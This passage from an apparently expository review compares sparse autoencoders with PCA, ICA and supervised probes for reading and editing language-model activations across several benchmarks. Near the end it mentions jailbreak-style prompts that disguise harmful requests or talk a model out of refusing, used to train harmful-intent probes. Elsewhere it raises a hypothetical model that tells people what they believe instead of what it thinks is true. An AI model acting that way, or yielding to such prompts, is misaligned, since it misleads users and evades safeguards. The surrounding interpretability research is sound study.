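In the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, however, the SAE features scored no higher than the individual coordinates. The researchers thought this was misleading because some coordinates stay high throughout a passage full of numbers, so a description such as "numeric values" distinguishes that passage from others without predicting anything about the tokens within it. When they scored the high-activation fragments and the random fragments separately, the SAE features scored higher in both groups. The explanation is reasonable, but the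 researchers proposed it after seeing an unfavourable result, and they described the whole comparison as preliminary.

### SAEBench and its PCA baseline

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a common set of tests for comparing SAEs on more than reconstruction. They included a PCA baseline fitted to 200 million activations from the SAEs' training data. The comparison is uneven in one respect, because PCA can supply at most 2,304 components on Gemma-2-2B, while the largest SAEs the group trained have about 65,000 features.

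Two of the tests matter most for a comparison with PCA. The first, sparse probing, measures how much information a few directions carry about a topic, such as world news. The test averages each direction's values within each article, ranks the directions by how far their averages differ between world news and other articles, and trains a linear probe on only the top few. High accuracy on new articles means those few directions carry most of the relevant information. The probe uses labels, but the method being tested finds its directions without them.

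Targeted probe perturbation also tests whether different topics have separate directions. It trains one probe per topic on the full activations, then removes the directions most relevant to one topic and measures how much each probe's accuracy drops. The score is the drop for the targeted topic minus the average drop for the others, so it is high only if the removal has little effect on the other topics.

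Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction often did not lead to better results on the other tests. Several designs that mainly improved reconstruction were hard to tell apart. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on five of eight measures, although their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of other designs at the same sparsity.

The sparsity objective can damage features that would otherwise be easy to understand. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both apply to "short", but the sparsity objective favors using one feature over two. Training can therefore build the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and switch off the general feature on that word. The general feature then activates on most words that start with S but not on an arbitrary few. Karvonen and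 colleagues call this feature absorption. In their first tests, in 2024, the newer designs with better reconstruction had more absorption. After the researchers improved their training of the original ReLU design, that design had the most.

### Independent component analysis

ICA looks for directions along which the activations' distribution is far from a bell curve, or Gaussian, whereas PCA looks for directions of high variance. Sums of many unrelated quantities tend to be Gaussian, so a direction that mixes many underlying variables should look roughly Gaussian, while one that isolates a sparse variable should have a spike at zero and a long tail.

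ICA first centres the activations and "whitens" them, rescaling them along their principal components until the variance is the same in every direction. This removes all the information that PCA uses. ICA then rotates the axes until the values along them are as far from Gaussian as possible.

The earlier example of two variables, a and b, that were each on independently for one input in ten shows what this adds. PCA could find only the plane that contained them. One measure of distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and large for a distribution with rare extreme values. For a variable that is on one time in ten, it is 5.11. Along a direction at an angle φ from a, it is

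5.11 (cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ)

This equals 5.11 along either variable and falls to 2.56 halfway between them, so ICA would choose the two true directions. But ICA cannot return more components than there are dimensions, so unlike an SAE, it could not recover the three directions in a plane from the first constructed example.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that interpretability researchers gave up on ICA too early. Previous work had used a standard implementation that often fails to settle on an answer when applied to language models. They made three changes:

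- They divide each activation by its length, which keeps massive activations from dominating the fit.
- They accept a result once 95 per cent of the components have stopped moving, instead of waiting for every last one.
- If a layer still fails, they try again with half as many components.

With one million activations per layer, these changes raised the number of usable layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 to 10 out of 12. Such a fit also needs far less data than the SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope project, which used 4 to 16 billion tokens to train each one.

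Liu and Han gave GPT-2 Small a paragraph in which "bank" sometimes means a financial institution and sometimes the edge of a river. In the model's first layer of fixed word vectors, every occurrence had the same components. In later layers, "bank" had strong components for finance and investment where someone queues to deposit a check, and for water and for sitting or crouching where the bank is grassy. The last occurrence, in the phrase "then a bank of earth", follows a mention of counters and vaults. It also had strong finance components, because the model had not yet processed "of earth".

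Liu and Han also had an expert check 127 component labels by writing new sentences that should or should not activate each component. The expert found support for 121 labels and partial support for the other six. The first annotators were already highly confident in these labels, so the check is only weak evidence of how many components are readable overall.

They then ran SAEBench's tests on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and the more recent Qwen 3.5 2B. In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with publicly available SAEs and consistently better than PCA. ICA and PCA have the same limit on the number of components, so this suggests that an unusual distribution is a better guide to useful directions than high variance. It also means that having fewer directions doesn't fully explain why PCA does worse than SAEs.

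In targeted probe perturbation, ICA outperformed the public SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of components. This may be partly because an SAE with a large dictionary can spread one topic over many features, so removing ten of them leaves much of the topic in place. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found on a related test that SAEs with smaller dictionaries did better with few edits, though the difference largely disappeared with up to 500. Liu and Han do not claim that ICA has an advantage with many edits, and they recommend it as a quick first look before deciding whether an SAE is worth the resources it requires. The two methods found many similar directions, but SAE features tended to be active on isolated tokens, while ICA components were often active across a run of related tokens.

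### Tests against random baselines

These scores don't directly show whether an SAE has found the variables the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first examined how the scores relate to finding the right variables on artificial data, where the right answers were known. They placed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

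In the simpler version, all the variables were equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 per cent of the variance and recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had an SAE direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

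The second version was more realistic, with some variables on for one input in 16 and others for fewer than one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, almost all of them for the most common variables. Training for reconstruction rewards an SAE mainly for capturing variables that occur often, and with 32 directions per dimension there are many ways to approximate an activation without using the right ones. Real variables also occur together in patterns, which this data left out, and Korznikov and colleagues expect those patterns to make recovery even harder.

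With real models, where nobody knows the right answer, they compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose training was deliberately restricted. One had decoder directions fixed at random values. Another could adjust its decoder directions, but had to keep each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A third had a fixed random encoder, so training changed only its thresholds and decoder. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. "Single-feature probing" is sparse probing with only the best feature. "Causal editing" tests whether swapping some feature values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" can make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts, such as the language spoken there, unchanged.

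| SAE | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretation, where guessing would score 0.5, the SAE that stayed near its random start scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The random encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7.

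The baseline that comes closest to a trained SAE is less random than it sounds. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts out almost perpendicular to any given target, and turning it 37 degrees towards the target raises their cosine similarity to 0.6. Training can therefore still align features partly with something real. But the scores held up fairly well under a stricter minimum of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees. Explained variance fell to 0.69, while probing accuracy was 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. The decoder fixed at random also reflects real activations, since the researchers drew its directions to match the activations' covariance, the same information PCA uses.

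Trained SAEs still had an advantage over the handicapped versions. Across two models and three layers, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Some tests could hardly have detected an advantage. In a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, every version, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing.

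High explained variance shows that a few directions per token can approximate the activations, but not that those directions are the network's own variables. A high interpretation score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active. This is useful to someone searching text, but the feature's direction may not matter to the model. Sparse probing has a further weakness because it picks the best feature from the whole dictionary, and among 73,728 features, a few will match almost any topic by chance. PCA has far fewer candidates, so part of an SAE's lead over PCA on this test may come only from having more features to choose from.

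Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs find interpretable features even in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Such a model's activations still depend on the words in its input, so some features can reflect patterns in the text instead of anything a model has learned.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with SAEs on a trained and a randomly initialised version of Pythia-1B. The SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher on most measures, with the exception of targeted probe perturbation. The higher scores are the best evidence from the developers of these tests that the scores reflect something learned. They caution against reading much into either result, because they designed most of the measures to compare SAEs on the same model, and probes on the random network start from a much lower accuracy.

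Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against the method. They propose that anyone introducing a new SAE design should report how far it outperforms the handicapped versions. Karvonen and colleagues had already argued that no single score is enough and that performance on practical tasks should carry the most weight.

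## Changing one property of a model's behaviour

If a direction represents a variable that a model uses, moving the activation along it should change what the model does. A good edit changes only the intended property. Much of the evidence on whether SAE features or principal components allow better edits comes from one small grammatical task, because researchers already know a lot about how a language model solves it.

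The task is indirect object identification. A model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject. To be correct, the model has to identify which name occurs twice and choose the other one.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which parts of a model's internal state an answer depends on. It uses two inputs that differ in one respect. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked with base sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". In the matching target sentence, another name, such as Vanessa, takes Bob's place. The procedure has four steps:

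1. Run the model on the target sentence, and save its activations at one layer and its final predictions.
2. Run the model on the base sentence up to the same layer.
3. At each token, replace all or part of the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the new predictions with the saved ones.

Replacing every activation in full reveals little, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received for the target sentence and must give the same answer. It is more informative to replace the activation only along a chosen set F of directions:

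x′ = x + Σⱼ∈F (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here x is the base activation, fⱼ is a direction, and cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are its values on the base and target sentences. For an SAE, fⱼ is a feature's direction and the values are the feature's activations. For PCA, fⱼ is a component and the values are the coordinates along it.

Suppose a "Bob" feature has the value 3 on the base sentence and 0 on the target, while a "Vanessa" feature goes from 0 to 2.5. Patching these two features subtracts 3 times the "Bob" direction and adds 2.5 times the "Vanessa" direction, which completes the edit. Principal components need not align with either name's direction. If the change points in a direction unrelated to the components, it has a small coordinate along nearly all of them. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the 127 components with the largest coordinates would then typically cover only half of the squared length of the change.

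PCA has an advantage if the researcher patches every component or feature, because patching all the principal components reproduces the target activation exactly. Patching all the SAE features gives the SAE's reconstruction of the target activation, plus the part of the base activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. That part may still contain traces of "Bob".

Cunningham and colleagues ran this comparison on Pythia-410M, whose activations each have 1,024 numbers, and fitted both methods to a broad corpus. For each method, an automated search ranked the directions so that patching each additional one usually brought the model's predictions closer to those for the target sentence. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, and averaged it over 50 examples.

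In a middle layer, the researchers could bring the predictions equally close to the target by patching fewer SAE features than principal components, and with a smaller total change to the activations. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not merely from learning a dictionary. SAEs with a stronger penalty had larger reconstruction errors, so they could not get as close to the target however many features the researchers patched.

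The result favours SAEs, but it covers one task in a small model from 2023. An edit also scores no higher for leaving other variables alone, because the target sentence differs from the base only in the name. PCA might have needed far fewer components if it had been fitted to the task's own sentences, where names account for much more of the variance.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) measured SAEs against directions computed from labels, because a comparison between two unsupervised methods does not show how good an edit could be. The paper used GPT-2 Small, in which earlier work had identified the attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that solve the task. Some of these heads detect the repeated name and its position. Others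 use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, so that the remaining name reaches the output.

Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. For each possible value of an attribute, they averaged a head's output over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. The output for the Mary and John sentence is then approximately

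a ≈ mean + u(object is Mary) + u(subject is John) + u(object comes first)

To change the indirect object from Mary to Alex, one subtracts the vector u(object is Mary) and adds u(object is Alex). This is the difference-of-means method with a separate vector for each name.

The researchers compared this supervised dictionary with "task SAEs", trained on activations from the templated sentences, and "full-distribution SAEs", trained on activations from general web text. Two of the tests checked whether the reconstructions contained the information the model needs for the task. In the sufficiency test, the researchers replaced the real activation with the reconstruction. If the reconstruction was good, the model still preferred the right name as strongly as before. In the necessity test, they kept only the average activation and the SAE's reconstruction error. If the reconstruction was good,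 the error contained too little information for the model to succeed. Task SAEs of the standard design did well on both tests, but full-distribution SAEs did not.

Editing was harder. The researchers let each edit remove or add at most two SAE features in total, matching a supervised edit, which removes one vector and adds one. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the true activation from the altered sentence. They also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed. Without that check, an SAE could do well by using one feature for every combination of two names and an order, without separating the attributes at all.

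Standard task SAEs were markedly worse at editing than the supervised dictionary, and standard full-distribution SAEs were worse still. Two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary when trained on the task sentences. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how large its value should be. These two designs did better when an algorithm chose the features that brought the activation closest to the desired one than when the researchers chose features by how well they matched a label such as "the object is Mary". An SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so training made a large difference on this task, unlike on some of the tests in SAEBench.

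These experiments show that an SAE can separate the variables of a task without labels, at least if it is trained on inputs that vary mainly in those variables. The practical benefit is small here because anyone who can generate the templated sentences already knows the names in them and can compute the averages directly. The full-distribution results come from the oldest SAE design, so they may understate what a TopK SAE trained on general text could do. The main comparison has no PCA baseline.

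### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods across several tasks and models. Part of it tests whether a method can isolate one variable in a computation. The researchers first write down a simple procedure the model might be following. For a multiple-choice question, the procedure finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position.

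Suppose one question labels its options A to D and has the right answer in fourth place, so the answer is "D". Another labels its options W to Z and has the right answer in second place, so the answer is "X". The researchers run the model on the first question and patch in some directions from the second. If those directions carry only the position, the model should answer "B", the letter in second place in the first question. If they carry the letter, it should answer "X". The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output. Replacing the whole activation changes both the position and the letter, so it cannot pass both tests at the same place in the model.

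The benchmark compares several sets of directions, using labelled examples for each. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is fully supervised and uses the examples to find the directions themselves. It starts from random perpendicular directions and trains them until swapping the activation along them has the required effect. For PCA, SAE features and individual neurons, the directions already exist, so the examples are used only to learn a mask that selects which ones to swap.

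The table gives average scores across layers for Llama 3.1 8B. The science questions come from school exams, and the colour questions give the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The city columns test whether swaps can change one fact about a city without changing others. The last column covers the carried one in two-digit addition.

| Directions | Answer position, science | Answer position, colours | City's continent | City's country | Carried one |
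|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 | 77 | 75 | 58 | 54 |
| Neurons | 69 | 66 | 68 | 53 | 47 |
| PCA | 72 | 53 | 62 | 48 | 37 |
| SAE | 55 | 58 | 64 | 50 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 47 | 46 | 53 | 47 | 35 |

DAS was best on average in nearly every test. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose, and the scores support this. They also call SAE features the second-worst option, ahead of only the whole activation, but the scores support that less consistently. SAE features scored 1 to 3 points higher than PCA on facts about cities in both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but 8 to 17 points lower on the science questions.

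The data used to fit each method may explain part of this pattern. The SAEs were public ones trained on a broad corpus, whereas the researchers computed the principal components from the task's own examples. There were thousands of science questions but only about 100 colour questions, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that this shortage made the components worse. In the 2023 patching experiment, PCA was not fitted to the task's examples, which may be why the results were so different.

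Even with 100 examples, PCA looks better if the researcher can choose the layer. At the best layer for the answer position in the colour questions, PCA scored 81 in Gemma 2 and 74 in Llama 3.1, while SAE features scored 65 in both. Swapping the whole activation also beat the SAE, with scores of 77 and 68. One possible reason is that an SAE patch leaves the original input's reconstruction error in place.

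For the indirect-object task, the benchmark measures each method's error in predicting the effect of swaps in GPT-2 Small. PCA had an error of 2.24 for the position of the subject and 2.33 for its name, close to the 2.22 and 2.35 for neurons. DAS had errors of 2.20 and 2.08. There is no SAE score for this task.

Later work has improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark in which methods with non-linear components gained substantially, so fixed directions may be part of the limitation. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a method that divides activations into regions and gives each region its own small set of directions, somewhat like a separate PCA for each. The method scored up to 15 points higher than SAEs on the colour questions and also beat PCA on Gemma. It finds the regions and directions without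 labels, but still needs a learned mask to select among them.

### Removing a gender cue without gender labels

In all of these tests, the researchers could vary the property they wanted to change. The available data do not always allow this. Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT for such cases in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They tested it on biographies of nurses and professors in which every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man. A linear probe trained on these data to recognise the profession can rely on gender instead.

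Labels don't help here because splitting the biographies by gender or by profession gives the same two groups, so the difference-of-means direction between women and men is the same as the one between nurses and professors. PCA on these activations can't distinguish the two properties either, because they never vary independently. A broad corpus includes female professors, male nurses and gendered words in many other contexts, so an SAE trained on it can have separate features for gender and profession. The information that separates the two properties comes from the broad corpus and from a person's judgement of what each feature means.

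SHIFT works as follows:

1. Estimate which SAE features most affect the probe's answers.
2. Have a person inspect those features and judge which ones are irrelevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero wherever they occur.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data with those features still switched off.

The probe read activations from Pythia-70M, averaged over each biography. On test data in which gender and profession were unrelated, it was right only 63 per cent of the time. SHIFT with retraining raised this to 93 per cent, matching the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data.

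The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task was too easy to justify much confidence in the method. Marks and colleagues removed 55 features, 10 of which came from the embedding, the fixed vector that the model assigns to each token before any processing. These 10 features can respond only to individual tokens, such as "she". Removing them alone worked almost as well as removing all 55, as the table shows for SHIFT without retraining. The last column is the probe's accuracy on its worst combination of gender and profession.

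| Features removed | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

The post then gives a much simpler solution, which is to delete the pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and train the probe on the remaining text. This reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, without an SAE. The comparison with SHIFT is slightly uneven because this probe used layer 1 and the SHIFT probe used layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5 per cent. But a researcher who wants a fair classifier can choose the layer, so word deletion is a serious alternative to SHIFT.

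Sam Marks, the first author of the SHIFT work, accepted that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task. He distinguished testing whether a method works as intended from testing whether it beats simpler methods. Switching off features could have left too much gender information in the activations for SHIFT to work. The experiment ruled this out, but it did not show that the task needed an SAE.

SHIFT may have succeeded only because switching off these features has the same effect as deleting gendered words. If so, it would fail wherever word deletion fails. Removing only the 45 deeper features raised accuracy from 63 to 84 per cent, which is weak evidence against this explanation, though it helped the worst group much less.

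In a later discussion, Marks said that the word-deletion result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but did not undermine the reason for trying it. He values the ability to remove a known cue without data that isolate it, though he is not sure that SAEs are useful for discovering that a probe relies on gender. His example of a harder problem is a model that might be telling people either what it thinks is true or what it thinks they believe. If both produce the same answers in all the available data, deleting words will not separate them. One commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, because a researcher willing to put this much effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating better data.

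### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

A more practical case comes from Benchify, a company that used language models to write fuzz tests, which check software by running it on many generated inputs. The models kept using regular expressions, a compact notation for matching patterns in text, even though tests written with ordinary string functions were less likely to raise false alarms. According to Marks, the company had already tried and given up on both better prompts and having a second model rewrite the answers. Each change to the long prompt that stopped the model from using regular expressions made it neglect another instruction.

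Tilde Research used SAE features to detect when a model was writing regular expressions and to steer it away from them. They reported better results than with directions from supervised probes, and few side effects. The edit may have been so precise because it depended on the feature's value. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing at tokens where it is already zero, so the edit could leave unrelated code unchanged. Removing a principal component would alter the activation at almost every token.

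Marks thought this might be the first use of SAEs on a problem that someone had run into in practice, but he doubted parts of the comparison. He thought collecting good training data for a probe would be annoying but not impossible, and he put the chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their data set at about 30 per cent. Another commenter pointed out that a program can easily detect regular expressions in the finished text, discard the output and let the model try again. Adam Karvonen, who had worked on the project, told Marks that the team had not considered this and that it would probably work well. He also said that Benchify had not put the SAE edit into production because it was busy with other parts of its software. He suggested that SAE steering is likely to be more useful where a simple text search cannot detect a failure.

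### Limiting what changes during fine-tuning

SAE features can also limit how training changes a model. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, matches images with text and can classify images without further training. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, raises its accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3 to 81.3 per cent. However, its average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and unusually difficult photographs, falls from 59.5 to 59.1 per cent. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried to prevent this loss with an SAE trained on the original model.

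They added two penalties to the training loss. If Δr is the change in an image's activation and Δs is the change in its SAE feature values, the first penalty is

‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖²

which is the part of the change that the SAE's features cannot account for. The second applies to any feature that is active on an image now but was inactive on it before fine-tuning. Together they push the model to adjust the strength of features it already used for an image instead of adding new ones. In one example, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "pirate ship" feature had overtaken the "schooner" feature, which was still active.

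The researchers also tested simpler penalties. One kept changes within a fixed set of principal components of the original activations. Two others penalised the size of the change, measured as either its squared length (L2) or the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates (L1).

| Penalty | ImageNet | Average on altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| L1 | 82.8% | 64.3% |
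| L2 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| PCA | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| SAE | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from limiting the change, and the choice of directions hardly matters. The SAE's lead over PCA on the altered images is no larger than the variation between its own training runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain over simple penalties marginal and see the main benefit as control over which features change. The model kept 78 per cent of its original features under the SAE penalty and 67 per cent under L2, but this measure uses the same SAE that supplied the penalty, so it probably favours the SAE. The SAE penalty had a larger lead on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera locations, scoring 38.1 against 34.7 for L2, though its score varied by about 1.6 points between runs.

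### Which edits suit sparse features

An SAE feature is better than a principal component for changing a property when the property is rare, the edit should do nothing where the property is absent, and the researcher has no inputs in which the property varies independently of others. Regular expressions in code and gender in the biased biographies both meet these conditions, although a simple operation on the text was a strong alternative in both cases. The advantage also depends on whether the SAE has a recognisable feature for the property and whether the reconstruction error carries little information about it.

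PCA is a better choice than a sparse autoencoder when the property has a value on every input and the researcher can generate many inputs in which that value varies, as with the position of a multiple-choice answer. But a researcher who can do this usually knows the value in each input, and DAS or a difference of means will then probably give a better edit than either unsupervised method.

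## Detecting and steering a concept named in advance

A researcher who can name a concept can usually collect labelled examples of it, such as prompts sorted into harmful and harmless. Deriving a linear probe or a difference-of-means direction from these examples takes very little compute. An SAE is worth using for this job only if it does better than these supervised methods, not just better than PCA, which ignores the labels when it chooses its directions. Most of the tests published since the start of 2025 favour the supervised methods, although SAE features come closer when labelled examples also guide the choice of feature.

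### Building a probe from SAE features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others were meant to be hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. The researchers recorded Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation on the last token of each text. They trained the probes on up to 1,024 examples and scored each by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe).

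An SAE with up to a million features offers far more inputs than a probe can use with so few examples. As in SAEBench's sparse probing, the researchers therefore ranked the features by the difference between their class means:

dᵢ = |mean of zᵢ on positive examples − mean of zᵢ on negative examples|

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i. Suppose one feature averages 2.0 on basketball players and 0.1 on other athletes, while a second averages 5.0 on both groups. The first ranks high because its difference is 1.9, but the second is not selected because its difference is zero, even though it is more active. The researchers kept the top 16 or 128 features and trained a logistic regression on their values. They used the least sparse SAEs available at each size because those gave the best probes in preliminary tests, while the number of features in the SAE hardly mattered.

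The rival probes read the activation directly. There were five kinds:

- logistic regression on all 3,584 numbers
- PCA regression
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text like the training examples closest to it
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

PCA regression fits principal components to the task's own activations and then trains a logistic regression on the coordinates along the first k of them:

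p = σ(b + Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ wⱼ vⱼᵀ(x − μ))

where σ turns the sum into a probability and k is at most 100. The labels set the weights wⱼ, so this is a supervised method, and a much stronger one than reading a concept off a single component. It amounts to a linear probe whose direction must lie within the k directions of greatest variance. This protects the probe from fitting noise in the other directions, but it fails if the property shows up mainly in those directions.

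Logistic regression on the full activation had the highest test score more often than PCA regression or any of the other three methods. In a side experiment on 60 of the tasks, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the first 20 principal coordinates of every token in the text. This usually did worse than a plain probe on the last token. On questions about everyday physics, for example, it scored 0.541 against the plain probe's 0.885. It scored higher on recognising medical abstracts about digestive diseases, with 0.677 against 0.618. These differences are hard to attribute to PCA alone, because joining the coordinates of many tokens also gives the classifier many more weights to fit.

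### The quiver of arrows

With this many methods and tasks, some SAE probe will have the highest test score somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". It asks how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available:

1. Train all five baselines and pick the one with the best AUC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training.
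2. Record that method's AUC on separate test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set of candidates, and pick and test again.
4. Subtract the first test result from the second.

Adding an SAE probe to the candidate methods can lower the final test score. If logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data, choosing the method with the higher validation score lowers the test score from 0.90 to 0.88.

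With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had half expected this, because an SAE's features leave out part of the activation. They hoped for better results where a dense probe, meaning one that uses the whole activation, has trouble. With few or unreliable labels, a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidents in the data, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features might not. They tried four such conditions:

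- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** positive examples make up anything from 5 to 95 per cent of the data.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels are flipped.
- **Covariate shift:** the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, for example because they are in another language.

SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of the four conditions, even though the procedure selected them on up to 40 tasks in some settings. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE. For label noise and covariate shift, where the validation data would be misleading, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The results for plentiful data, scarce data, class imbalance and label noise also held on Llama 3.1 8B. Among eight SAE designs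 from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones performed slightly better at most, and the difference was well within random variation.

A single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text but failed under covariate shift. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it responded strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", was accurate for the original English text but did not indicate that the feature would miss the French phrase.

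The most favourable result for SAEs came from a set of sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled as grammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the feature matched the majority vote much more often than logistic regression did. This makes sense, because logistic regression was trained on the wrong labels and the SAE was not. But over all sentences the two were about equally accurate, and the high-confidence errors of an ordinary logistic regression also revealed the bad labels.

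*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post on the same project, reports that SAE results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers built a stronger baseline. They still found it considerably easier to spot flaws in a data set with SAE features, because public tools already show what each feature responds to.

### Reading every token

A probe on the last token can miss something mentioned only in the middle of a text. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE features had a slight advantage over raw activations in detecting misuse of biology when the classifier used the highest value of each feature, or of each activation coordinate, anywhere in the prompt. This method suits SAE features because a high value means that the feature's concept appeared somewhere. The highest value of an arbitrary activation coordinate has no such meaning, so the raw activations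 were a weak baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the experiment on 60 tasks. SAE probes on the last token had beaten the baselines on only 2.2 per cent of tasks. Using maximum values over all tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the baseline its own way to read the whole text:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The attention probe applies two learned vectors, q and v, to the activation xₜ on each token t. The vector q determines how much weight the token gets, and v measures the property on that token. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

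The attention probe beat the best SAE probe at recognising hate speech, scoring 0.812 against 0.788, while the last-token probe scored 0.722. At recognising happy tweets, the best SAE probe and the attention probe were nearly equal, at 0.853 and 0.851. So SAE classifiers can be competitive when the evidence is spread over a text, but much of their apparent lead arose because they used every token and were compared with a probe that used only the last.

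Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat probes on safety-related data. Their classifiers used all of an SAE's features, pooled over tokens and reduced to on or off, but they compared them only with probes on a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues reduced features to on or off in their own pooled experiment, the results got worse.

### Detecting harmful intent

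In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the same idea on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to generalize better than a dense probe when the style of the prompts changed, because it would be less able to fit irrelevant patterns.

The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with text meant to disguise them or to talk the model out of refusing. Some harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked only for an innocuous task, such as a word count. A probe therefore could not succeed by spotting alarming words. A prompt kept its "harmful" label whether or not the model refused it. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with disguises and innocuous tasks absent from the training data.

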